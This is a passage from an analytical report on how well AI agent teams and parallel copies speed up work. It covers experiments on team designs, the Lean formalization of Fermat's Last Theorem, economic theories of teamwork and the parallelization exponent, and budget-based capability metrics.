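Rybin also estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves about 0.4% of minor open mathematics problems in one attempt. More attempts would help if the model had a 0.4% chance on every such problem, but not if it can solve one problem in 250 and none of the others. Rybin thinks the second case is mostly right but says the question needs more experiments.

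## How much do teams of cooperating AI agents gain?

Each copy in a team does only part of the task, whereas in a deep run or a set of independent attempts every copy does the whole task. Experiments on teams have found anything from a 2.6-fold speed-up to a slowdown, depending mostly on how the task can be split and who splits it. The largest teams have produced the most striking results, but nobody has run a single agent on the same projects for comparison.

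### How a team works

In a common design, a lead agent splits the request into subtasks and writes instructions for each one. Each subtask goes to a worker agent with its own context window and tools. The lead merges and checks the workers' results, then either finishes or starts another round.

Suppose a lead agent splits the job of building an online shop among three workers, one on the database, one on the login system and one on the product pages. The workers can't start until the lead has finished planning. Each starts with little more than its instructions, so it rereads files that the lead has already read. Two workers may edit the same file, with the later version overwriting the earlier one. The database worker may store a price in cents while the pages worker expects dollars, because neither can see what the other has decided. The lead has to wait for the slowest worker before it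 can merge all the work, and it then has only the files and short summaries, because the reasoning behind them stayed in the workers' contexts.

An agent doing the whole job alone has none of these costs, though its context fills up sooner.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compare this design with three others. Independent workers do not communicate, and a program simply joins their outputs. Decentralized workers message one another and try to reach agreement. A hybrid team has a lead, but its workers can also message each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear reply, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers without a hierarchy.

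### Speed-up on tasks of known structure

Mieczkowski and colleagues found that teams of agents sped up when the researchers assigned the subtasks and slowed down when the agents chose their own. They used three coding jobs: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of simulated data and a program that draws an image. Each job had 20 subtasks with their own tests. The researchers made three versions of each job, with different dependencies between the subtasks, and gave them to teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. They repeated every trial five times.

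| Version | Dependencies among the 20 subtasks | Amdahl's bound, two agents | Amdahl's bound, five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 18 independent | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Mixed | 10 in a chain, 10 independent | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Highly serial | 16 interdependent | 1.1 | 1.2 |

When the pieces were assigned in advance, teams gained most on the highly parallel version, less on the mixed version and almost nothing on the serial version. The speed-up on the highly parallel version was only about 2.2, well below Amdahl's bound. GPT-5.2 and Gemini accounted for most of the shortfall, while Claude's teams were not significantly below the bound.

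Amdahl's formula is a questionable ceiling for the mixed version, because it assumes that the other agents are idle during the serial part. One agent could work through the chain of ten while another did the ten independent subtasks, giving a speed-up of 2 rather than the formula's 1.3. If the longest chain sets the ceiling instead, the teams had more room to improve than the published comparison suggests.

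On the serial jobs, teams whose agents were assigned pieces of the work used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent but finished 1.13 times as fast.

Agents that chose their own subtasks edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' files, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were finished. Their teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned subtasks. They also spent more rounds talking without completing anything. Larger teams used more tokens but were no faster. Choosing their own subtasks did let fast agents take work that slow ones had not started, and the typical wait for the slowest teammate fell from 2.64 to 1.42 seconds a round.

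The researchers had specified every dependency beforehand, while agents on a real project have to discover them. The subtasks were also small, so one agent could probably have held the whole job in its context, and handling jobs too large for that is one of the main reasons to use a team.

### The same budget for one agent or several

Kim and colleagues measured success instead of time. They gave a single agent and each kind of team the same total budget of reasoning tokens. They tested nine models on six benchmarks, for 260 combinations in all. The table gives average scores.

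| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | 35% | 17% |

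In the finance tasks, one agent in a team could read regulatory news while others examined company filings and the effects on operations. A single agent ran its searches one after another and did not pursue any of them far enough.

In PlanCraft, an agent has to make objects in the game Minecraft. A single agent made a diorite wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. A team split the work among three workers, with one handling the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the recipe took one step to find and everyone could already see the inventory.

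Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, teams scored 0.3% below single agents. Coordination used up the teams' token budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a team with a lead took 27.7 and a hybrid team took 44.3, so teams had far fewer tokens per turn.

The study's budgets averaged only 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, while AISI's evaluations allowed millions. With 4,800 tokens, an agent can easily keep everything in one context, and a few messages use up a large share of the budget. The study is therefore good evidence that teams waste effort on short tasks, but weak evidence about projects that last for days.

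Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower the score when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This finding held up best under their statistical checks. Their formula for predicting scores explains only 37% of the variation, but it picked the best of the five designs in 87% of the cases held back for testing. The two coding benchmarks used only 20 problems per combination, so any single result from them could be off by about 20 percentage points.

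*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a summary on Google's research blog, reports the widely noticed figure that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while a lead agent that checks the work held this to 4.4 times. These numbers are estimates, made from the record of each run, of the extra work that mistakes caused. But the share of tasks that failed was only 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for a single agent.

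More agents helped only up to a point. In tests with up to nine copies, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, but total token use rose with every agent added. Tokens per agent can fall simply because each agent does a smaller share of the work.

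### What a worker doesn't know

*SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs subtasks in parallel only when it expects this to be faster. The paper starts from two kinds of extra work that a lone agent avoids: *re-exploration*, or workers rediscovering what the lead already knows, and *alignment*, or making separately written pieces fit together.

It is hard to keep workers from repeating a lead agent's exploration, because the lead's instructions contain only part of what it learned. After an agent has read a codebase for half an hour, its context includes how the files are named, which functions already exist and which approaches it rejected, and all of this influences what it writes later. A worker that gets a paragraph of instructions has to find out the rest again or guess, and five workers may guess differently.

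The system divides a job into layers, so that every subtask depends only on earlier layers, and compares two estimates for each layer:

serial cost = τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ

parallel cost = max(τ₁, …, τₙ) + re-exploration + alignment

Here τᵢ is the number of tokens the lead expects subtask i to produce. Suppose a layer has four subtasks of 6,000, 5,000, 5,000 and 4,000 tokens. Doing them in turn takes 20,000 tokens, generated one after another. If alignment adds 2,000 and re-exploration adds none, working in parallel shortens that sequence to 8,000, a ratio of 2.5. If alignment adds 6,000, the parallel sequence is 12,000 tokens long and the ratio is 1.7. SquidAgent works in parallel only when the ratio is above 1.9, to allow for bad estimates, so it would do the layer in parallel in the first case and one subtask at a time in the second.

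The estimates are in tokens because models are poor at predicting how long they will take. Across 59 subtasks, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.77 for tokens and 0.16 for time. Models tend to answer with the time a person would need. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a similar case, in which agents estimated that a step would take weeks and an agent finished it in two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part.

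SquidAgent also tries to reduce both kinds of overhead. It starts each worker from a copy of the lead's conversation, so the worker begins with everything the lead has read and decided. Before a parallel layer, the lead writes down shared conventions, such as names, formats and how the pieces connect. Copying the conversation saves the workers time, but the chips then have to process that longer context repeatedly for every worker.

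The researchers tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on nine jobs, including a survival game, an online shop and a linear algebra tutorial. On average, the system finished 2.6 times as fast as a single Claude Code agent, and its work was about as good (98.2% against 97.1% on checklists graded by Claude Opus 4.6). Of the six other systems tested, only one produced words faster than the single agent.

They then removed one part at a time, on four of the jobs:

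| Version | Words delivered per second |
|---|---|
| Full system | 42.9 |
| No rule, so every eligible layer runs in parallel | 29.1 |
| Workers don't inherit the lead's conversation | 30.9 |
| No shared conventions | 32.6 |

Writing everything in parallel can be slower when parts of a task depend on one another. The clearest example is a mathematics reference book with six chapters that could be written in parallel and four appendices that referred to one another. Writing the appendices one after another raised the speed for the whole book from 34–41 words a second to 45–51.

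The threshold of 1.9 is almost exactly the point where the system changes its decision on this book. The book was one of the nine test jobs, so the overall results may slightly overstate how well the rule works. The rule also ignores time spent on tools, so it suits work that is mostly writing and would do worse where agents spend hours compiling code or running experiments.

### Counting the longest chain of steps

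A team's total number of steps is a poor guide to how long it takes. Suppose a lead agent takes ten steps to plan, five workers running in parallel take 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 steps, and the lead takes another ten to merge the results. The team takes 170 steps in total, but its *critical-path length*, the number of steps that have to happen one after another, is only 60 (the lead's 20 plus the slowest worker's 40).

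An evaluation with a 100-step limit would stop this team if it counted every step, but would let it finish if it counted only the steps on the critical path. The total number of steps is a better guide to cost, while the length of the critical path is a better guide to the shortest possible waiting time. Counting steps or tokens along the path also has an advantage over timing the run, because a busy server doesn't change the count.

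Measuring the team's speed-up requires a separate run by a single agent, because the team's 170 steps include some that a lone agent would not need, such as rereading files and merging work. If a lone agent could do the job in 110 steps, the speed-up is 110/60, or about 1.8. Dividing 170 by 60 would overstate it as 2.8.

The count also depends on what the researcher treats as one step. Kim and colleagues define the sequential depth of a team with a lead as r, the number of rounds. But a worker may take up to k steps in a row within each round. With four rounds and five steps per worker per round, the chain can be 20 steps long, plus the lead's own steps.

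Working in layers, where each layer must finish before the next starts, can make the critical path longer than the task requires. Suppose subtasks A and B can run in parallel, with A taking 8,000 tokens and B taking 2,000. C needs A's result and takes 2,000 tokens, while D needs B's result and takes 8,000. With layers, the critical path is 8,000 tokens for A and B plus 8,000 for C and D, or 16,000 in all. If D can start as soon as B is done, both chains finish after 10,000. The total work is 20,000 tokens either way, so the speed-up is 1.25 with layers and 2 without them.

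### Teams on large projects

Some teams have worked on far bigger jobs than those in these experiments. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, and the compiler can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. The newsletter *Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports Anthropic's figure that teams of its Mythos model write large programs three times as fast as one agent. Without knowing the size of the teams, we can't tell how much each extra agent added.

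Anthropic reports six billion output tokens for the Fermat project, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. At the $40 per million listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that output would cost $240,000, excluding input tokens. The output averages around 460 tokens for each of the 13 million lines, so most of it must have gone on reasoning, failed attempts and messages.

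People gave the agents very little direction. They wrote the one-line statement of the goal but no other mathematics or Lean code. A researcher occasionally commented on priorities, for example that the agents should finish a theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur soon.

The first attempts, in which the agents lost track of the project, supplied about 7% of the lines in the finished proof, excluding automatically generated text. Prove2Me, a platform built at Columbia University, rescued the effort. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), the platform splits a large theorem into small proof obligations and records how they depend on one another. Agents used this record to decide what to prove next. They could also search plain-language descriptions of existing theorems, which made it easier to reuse a theorem than to prove it again. The final proof uses 29,500 of the 30,300 theorems they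 proved.

### Why formal proof divides so well

Although the theorems in a proof of this size rest on one another, the agents didn't have to prove them in order. In Lean, an agent can prove a theorem while assuming the statements it relies on, and someone else can prove those later. Prove2Me checks each proof individually against the statements it relies on. Dependencies between theorems therefore cause much less waiting than dependencies in building a house, where nobody can paint a wall before it is built.

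On the ninth day of the Fermat run, the agents had all 16 steps of one major argument in place, although a foundational result those steps depended on was still unproved. Two of the deepest parts of the proof remained unfinished until 10 p.m. on the eleventh day, when an agent proved the last open statement. That completed both parts and Fermat's Last Theorem itself within the same minute.

Formal statements also remove much of the work of keeping agents aligned. A worker on the online shop has to guess what the others will expect from its code, whereas a Lean statement specifies exactly what an agent has to prove, and any proof Lean accepts will do. The agents' 13 million lines could therefore differ in style from one file to the next without breaking anything. Lean also rejected faulty proofs automatically, so the lead didn't have to judge the quality of every piece.

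A statement can still be false as written, in which case nobody can prove it and the work that relies on it may have to change. The agents usually had others check a statement before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several mistakes early. On the eleventh day, a false lemma got past one reviewer, but another agent computed a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that needed the lemma. Repairs could be quick. On the ninth day, agents found a false statement at 10:10 a.m., and by 12:54 p.m. they had corrected it and proved the whole branch that contained it.

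The agents also worked from a published account of Andrew Wiles's proof that already divided the argument into major theorems. Someone looking for a new proof has no such outline, and may learn that an approach fails only after finishing much of it. The speed of formalization is therefore weak evidence about how well a team could divide the search for new mathematics.

Anthropic reports no single-agent run of the same job, so the speed-up is unknown. At 50 tokens a second, one copy would need 3.8 years to write what the Fermat team wrote in 11 days, but much of that output may have been for coordination. If a lone agent needed only a tenth as many tokens, it would take about four and a half months, and the team would still have been about 12 times as fast. This assumes one agent could keep track of the project through many thousands of summaries of its own work, which no experiment has tested.

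## What does the economics of teamwork say about adding identical workers?

Psychologists and economists have long studied when adding a worker helps. Their theories are about people, who need wages and training and tend to make different mistakes, so not all of them carry over to AI. But they explain why five copies of the same model can be very useful on one task and worse than a single copy on another.

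### How the members' work combines

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks by how the members' contributions combine. On an *additive* task, such as filling sandbags, the group's output is the sum of what everyone does. On a *disjunctive* task, such as solving a riddle, the group does as well as its best member. On a *conjunctive* task, such as climbing a mountain on one rope, it does only as well as its weakest member. On a *compensatory* task, the group averages its members' judgments, so some of their errors cancel.

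Each type corresponds to a way of testing AI. The table assumes five copies that make independent errors and are each right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers.

| Task type | Matching test | Result with five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Tasks completed when each copy has its own | 3 tasks on average, against 0.6 for one copy |
| Disjunctive | pass@k | 99% chance that at least one is right |
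| Compensatory | Majority vote, or the average of several estimates | 68% chance that the majority is right |
| Conjunctive | Success in every one of k attempts, or a job whose k parts must all work | 8% chance that all are right |

Steiner's types describe the best a group could achieve. According to the University of Oregon's *Group Problem Solving*, a group's actual productivity is this potential minus "process losses", such as poor communication. The University of Oregon's *Task performance* adds that a group can match its best member only if it recognizes who that is. On the Colombian law questions, for example, the majority vote scored 14 points lower than a perfect judge of the same 15 answers would have.

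Tasks also differ in whether people can split them. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong contrasts painting a house, which is divisible, with moving a piano, which everyone has to do together. A large project usually combines several types of task. In the Fermat project, the agents' output of theorems was additive. The proof as a whole was conjunctive, since one false theorem could have invalidated everything that relied on it. Each theorem was disjunctive, because one correct proof from any agent was enough, and Lean could verify it.

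Even for people, these categories don't determine how large the gain will be. *The Task Space*, a paper on team research, finds that it is still unclear exactly when interacting groups do better than people working independently.

### When every step has to work

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the accident to introduce a theory of production in which one mistake can ruin the whole product. Leaving out machinery and other capital, his formula for a job with n tasks is:

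expected output = n · B · q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

B is the output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. Each q is the quality of the worker on that task, meaning the average share of the product's value that remains after their work. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins one product in 20, or one who reduces every product's value by 5%.

Suppose a job has ten steps. If each worker gets their step right 90% of the time, the job succeeds 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Kremer assumes that a firm can't replace one good worker on a step with two mediocre ones. A firm can hire more workers who are 90% reliable and start more production lines, but 65% of the products will still be faulty.

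For AI copies, whether this assumption holds depends on how the work is checked. Suppose a reliable check follows every step, and a second copy redoes the step whenever the first one fails. Both copies fail 1% of the time, so pairs of 90% copies match the 99% worker, and the job again succeeds 90% of the time. If the only check comes at the end, the 90% copies need six complete attempts at the job to do as well. If there is no check, extra copies don't help.

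Shared errors weaken the case for pairs. If the second copy repeats the first one's mistake half the time, a step fails 5.5% of the time and the whole job succeeds only 57% of the time. Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently, which is much safer to assume about two people than about two copies of one model.

Because the qualities multiply, improving one step helps more when the other steps are good. In a ten-step job, raising one step from 90% to 99% adds 8 points to the success rate if the other nine are at 99%, but only 3.5 points if they are at 90%. Kremer concludes that firms with good workers will pay the most for another good one, so workers of similar skill end up together. When a job runs in stages and a mistake destroys everything made so far, the best workers should take the last stages. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas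 and painted most of a figure before he did the face and hands. A developer with one expensive model and several cheap ones could likewise use the expensive one for the last stages.

Dividing a job among more workers does not in itself add risk. Kremer sees no reason why a mistake should become more likely if one worker puts on the bolt and another puts on the nut. A team of agents is less reliable than one agent only if passing work between them creates new ways to fail, such as the mismatched prices in the online shop.

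### Joint work, specialists and managers

Individual contributions to a team's work can be hard to measure. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave the example of two men who lift heavy cargo into a truck together. Anyone can see how much they loaded in a day, but not how much each man contributed, so either can ease off at the other's expense. Alchian and Demsetz argued that firms solve this with a supervisor who watches the team, keeps whatever is left after paying it, and so has a reason to watch carefully.

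Copies of a model aren't paid and have no reason to prefer leisure, so the incentive problem mostly disappears. Working out which agent caused a failure is still difficult, but a developer, unlike an employer, can rerun the whole job without one of the agents. With ten agents, leaving out each one in turn and repeating every run five times takes 50 extra runs.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that the cost of coordinating specialists often limits the division of labor more than the size of the market does. Adam Smith had pointed to market size, since a village can't keep a full-time wig maker busy. People gain from specializing because they get better at what they do all day. A model's parameters usually stay fixed while it works, so ten copies have the same skills however they divide the job. Dividing it gives them shorter contexts and an earlier finish, but they need the same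 kind of coordination as human specialists.

Luis Garicano's 2000 theory of hierarchies explains why organizations have managers who mostly solve problems. It is inefficient for everyone to learn how to handle rare cases, so workers learn the common ones and pass the rest up to a few experts, as long as asking for help is easy enough.

A hierarchy of identical copies can't work this way, because the copy at the top has the same knowledge as the copy below it. It can only add another attempt or a view of the whole project. A hierarchy of different models can work because the models differ in ability and price. Suppose a small model tries 100 problems at $1 each, answers 80 and passes the other 20 to a large model that costs $10 per problem. The total is $300, compared with $1,000 if the large model does everything. However, the small model has to detect its own failures. If ten of its 80 answers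 are wrong, those errors stay in the result.

### Late projects and instant newcomers

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s, argued in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late project can delay it further, which is known as Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn the system from the people building it, somebody has to divide the work again, and a bigger team has more people to keep informed.

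Suppose five programmers have 20 person-weeks of work left, so they will finish in four weeks. Their manager adds five more, each of whom needs the full attention of an experienced colleague for two weeks. Nobody makes progress in that time, and then ten people finish the work in another two weeks, so the project still takes four weeks. The team has also gone from 10 pairs of colleagues to 45, so any extra time they spend keeping one another informed makes the project late.

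New copies of a model can skip most of the training that new workers need. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that they can start with the same parameters and context as existing copies, and share code and experiment records without years of education. If the five newcomers were copies that knew everything the first five knew, the project would take two weeks plus the time the 45 pairs spent coordinating. Copies also can't leave to start a competing company.

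The drawback of identical copies is that they think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He expects that developers could eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human ones, but considers the lack of variety a severe limitation today.

Avoiding duplicate work matters most in research, because a second copy of a proof adds almost nothing, whereas a second copy of a car is as useful as the first. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas and 100 researchers each pick one at random. On average they will cover only about 63 ideas, because some picks overlap. If they coordinate through a shared list, they can cover all 100. Copies with identical preferences and no list may all choose the same idea.

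### The parallelization exponent

Economists fold all these losses into a single number, the parallelization exponent λ. It comes from a model of technological progress by Charles Jones:

growth rate of technology = c · I^λ / A^β

I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and c is a constant. β measures how much harder new ideas get to find as technology advances, while λ measures how well researchers work in parallel at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them multiplies the rate by only 2^0.5, or about 1.4. Economists call this diminishing return from adding researchers at the same time the "stepping on toes" effect.

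In earlier models, with λ = 1 and β = 0, a country that doubled its researchers would permanently double its growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized economies contradicts this. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, report that American research input grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, or nearly thirtyfold in total, while productivity grew by only 1.41% a year.

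The effect of extra workers depends heavily on λ:

| Increase in workers | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 50 times | 2.2 | 4.8 | 7.1 | 15.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 times | 4.0 | 15.8 | 31.6 | 126 | 1,000 |

λ is very hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to the American data and estimated λ at 1.33, with a standard error of more than 0.8, so the true value could be close to zero or well above 1. Because research input and productivity both rose steadily over the period, with a correlation of 0.974, the data can't distinguish a high λ combined with fast-growing difficulty from a low λ combined with slow-growing difficulty. The 66 yearly observations carry about as much information on this point as three independent ones.

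Their best estimate comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test each proposed change by having versions of the program play each other, and they publish the number of tests per day. With tests as the research input, λ was 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. This suggests a range of about 0.24 to 0.55, so fifty times the input would give between 2.5 and 8.5 times the progress. The input is tests, so the estimate describes the return to more experiments and is weak evidence about the return to more programmers. It could also be biased if people ran more tests whenever chess programming looked promising.

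Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled earlier studies and found an average estimate of only about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher when researchers measured the input in labor.

The figure of 0.4 often cited in discussions of AI matches the Stockfish result, but it has another origin too. In the online discussion of Greenblatt and Lifland's essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one participant used it as about the harshest penalty they had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software engineering. The more optimistic 0.7 is a judgment, not based on a measurement like the Stockfish one, and is midway between 0.4 and the value of 1 that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assumed in their 2020 study of whether ideas are getting harder to find.

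None of these numbers describes copies of an AI model. Erdil and colleagues say money is a poor measure of research input because newly trained researchers may be less able than those already working, and more spending partly just raises wages. Either problem could make λ look lower than it is. The thousandth copy of a model is exactly as able as the first, so λ might be higher for copies. But copies with the same habits may duplicate one another's work more than people do, which would make λ lower.

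λ also affects whether a laboratory should buy speed or copies. In the faster modes that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, each doubling of speed multiplies the price per token by about 1.7. A laboratory with a fixed budget that doubles the speed of its agents can therefore afford only 29% as many of them. If progress is proportional to speed and λ is 0.4, the smaller, faster group makes 23% more progress than the larger one. If λ is 0.7, it makes 15% less. The two options are equal at a λ of about 0.57, which is well inside the range of values people use. This calculation assumes that the agents never wait for experiments, which would make speed less valuable.

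### Human judgment as the serial part

Most agents still work for people, who have to explain what they want and check what they get. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats this human work as the serial part in Amdahl's law. A task consists of many small decisions. The agent can handle the routine ones, but a fraction ν are novel, meaning the agent can't guess what the person wants.

Suppose a task has 1,000 decisions, 30% of them novel, and explaining one decision takes one unit of effort. Explaining the novel ones takes 300 units, and checking the output takes 50. In one of Liang's simulated cases, the agent gets 30% of the novel decisions and 95% of the routine ones right, which leaves 245 errors. Each takes two units to correct, so the person spends 840 units in total. A much better agent, which also catches most of its own errors, reduces the total to about 360. But 300 of those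 units are still explanation, which no improvement in the agent's accuracy can remove. With either agent, doubling the size of the task doubles the human effort.

Liang extends this to teams of people who each direct their own agents:

time = cE/n + βn + γτn

E is the size of the task, n the number of people and c the human effort per decision. β is the effort of coordinating with each additional person. τ is how much faster the agents make each person, and γτ is the effort of fitting the extra output together. With Liang's numbers, the best team size for a task of 5,000 decisions falls from 100 people without AI to 18 with agents that make each person ten times as productive, but the time needed falls only from 100 units to 55. Most of the fall in team size comes from having less human work to share, since the best team would still shrink to 32 if γ were zero.

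The model's assumptions guarantee that human effort grows in proportion to the task, and the simulations only illustrate this, as Liang acknowledges. The weak point is the claim that novel work has to happen in sequence. The formula for teams divides all the human work, including the novel decisions, among n people, so those decisions can't all depend on one another. A person also may not need to explain every decision separately, because one general instruction can settle many. Liang notes that an agent that learned during a task would need fewer and fewer explanations, and considers this the most likely way for the theory to fail.

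Liang also applies the theory to AI that does research on its own. If 10% of scientific work is a chain of insights that each build on the last, and agents make everything else instant, progress can speed up at most tenfold. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could get through a year's worth of such insights in under four days, but a hundred copies at human speed could not. The 10% is an assumption, so the model is not evidence of how fast science will go. In March 2026 Liang also concluded that AI would be mediocre at pushing the frontier of knowledge, except in fields like mathematics, where a computer can verify results. Two months later OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which showed that the exception covers some very hard problems.

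### Bottlenecks between research tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not the Charles Jones behind λ), models a research project as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The rate of progress is an average of the output on all the tasks, and a parameter θ sets the kind of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so high output on one task makes up for low output on another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic average, in which the weakest tasks count most, so low output on one task holds back the whole project. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one of them improves a millionfold, the harmonic average rises only to just under 2. Amdahl's law is a case of θ = −1, since the speed of a whole computation is the harmonic average of the speeds of its parts.

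Suppose machines take a third of a research budget, θ is −1, and the machines suddenly become infinitely good at their tasks. The machine tasks no longer slow the research down, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Machines this good also cost nothing to use, so the laboratory can move their third of the budget to the human tasks, which speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5. The limit is 2.25 times the original speed. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need telescopes or centrifuges, the limit is 1.44 times.

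Automating more human tasks matters far more than improving AI at the tasks it already does. With infinitely capable AI and the same starting point, automating 25% of the human tasks raises the limit to 4 times, 50% raises it to 9 times, and 90% raises it to 225 times. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. By Jones's calculation, such a country couldn't speed up a field tenfold if more than about half of the field's human research tasks must be done outside a computer. Mathematics and software have few such tasks, so their limit is much higher than that of drug development or particle physics.

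The results depend heavily on θ. Jones cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the typical one. However, that study compared teams of people with different abilities, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones also argues from experience that although a computer does in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, economics has not sped up to match.

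Jones's model has no penalty for crowding. Within any one task, twice as many machines or people produce twice as much, and doubling the whole budget initially doubles the rate of progress, as if λ were 1. A stepping-on-toes effect would slow progress further, in addition to the bottlenecks in his model. If λ were 0.4, doubling the budget would raise the rate of progress by only 32%.

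## Which capability metrics can handle budgets and parallel work?

Benjamin Jones's formula takes as given how much people and machines get done on each research task. For machines, that depends on the budget and how many copies share it. In July 2026 METR published a taxonomy that builds nearly all its capability metrics from two curves, agent(x) and human(x), which give the scores that an AI agent and a person each reach after spending x.

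A budget can be set in money, tokens or hours, and the unit determines which resources it limits. A model can run on a faster server without using more of a token budget, or run extra copies in parallel without using more of a time budget. A budget in money comes closest to limiting both, since companies bill for every copy and charge more for their fast modes.

The taxonomy doesn't discuss copies or waiting time for each metric, but their effects follow from the formulas.

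| Metric | Formula | Effect of extra copies | Effect of waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | agent(x) at a chosen x | They use up the budget, unless each copy has its own limit | None, unless x is in hours |
| Score at the plateau | agent(x) where more spending stops helping | They can keep the score rising, so that no plateau appears | None |
| Spending at a fixed score | smallest x with agent(x) ≥ target | They add to x | None, unless x is in hours |
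| Cost of one correct answer | cost per attempt ÷ success rate | None, since the formula assumes one attempt at a time | None |
| Time horizon | human time t at which the agent's success rate is 50% | None, since every run counts separately | None, since only the human's time counts |
| Expenditure horizon | largest x with agent(x) ≥ human(x) | They add to x | None |
| Cost relative to a human | human's cost of reaching a target ÷ agent's cost | They add to the agent's cost | None, unless both costs are in hours |

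### Fixing the budget or the score

Most benchmark tables give the score at a fixed budget. That is enough when the score levels off at a small budget, as it did on HealthBench. If the score keeps rising, the ranking can depend on the budget the tester chose. A limit on each attempt also does little to restrict the total budget used if the tester allows any number of attempts.

The alternative is to raise the limit until the score stops improving. METR gives this as the rule in its 2025 time-horizon paper, where models got enough tokens for their success rate to plateau. METR still checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. The rule works for single runs, but repeated attempts with a reliable checker may never reach a plateau. The taxonomy cites a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on this point. AlphaCode, a programming system, solved close to 0% of its problems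 with one attempt, more than 15% with 1,000 attempts and more than 30% with a million.

A tester can also fix the score and measure the resources a model needs to reach it, but the result depends heavily on the unit. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on an index of coding tasks, using a third of the tokens. Each token cost 2.5 times as much, so the two models cost about the same per task. The newer model was therefore three times as efficient in tokens but only slightly better for the money.

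This metric is undefined for a model that can't reach the target at any budget. That is a serious gap because much of the progress AISI measured came from newer models solving tasks that older ones never solved.

### The cost of one correct answer

In 2025, Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues proposed a metric called cost-of-pass, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. A model that succeeds 20% of the time needs five attempts on average, so at $2 an attempt a correct answer costs $10. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that checking them is free, and that the model stops at the first success.

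Someone in a hurry might run attempts in batches of ten until one succeeds. Each batch has an 89% chance of producing a correct answer, so the average is 1.12 batches. A correct answer then costs about $22 and arrives 4.5 times sooner than it would with one attempt at a time, but the formula gives $10 in both cases.

Cost per correct answer also breaks down when a model never solves a problem, because the cost is then infinite. Erol and colleagues avoid this by calculating the cost separately for each problem and using a human expert's cost wherever it is lower. If a model solves one problem for $2 and always fails on another that an expert would solve for $150, the average cost of a correct answer is $76.

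GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, has a related measure that does count time. An expert reviews the model's work and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × human's time

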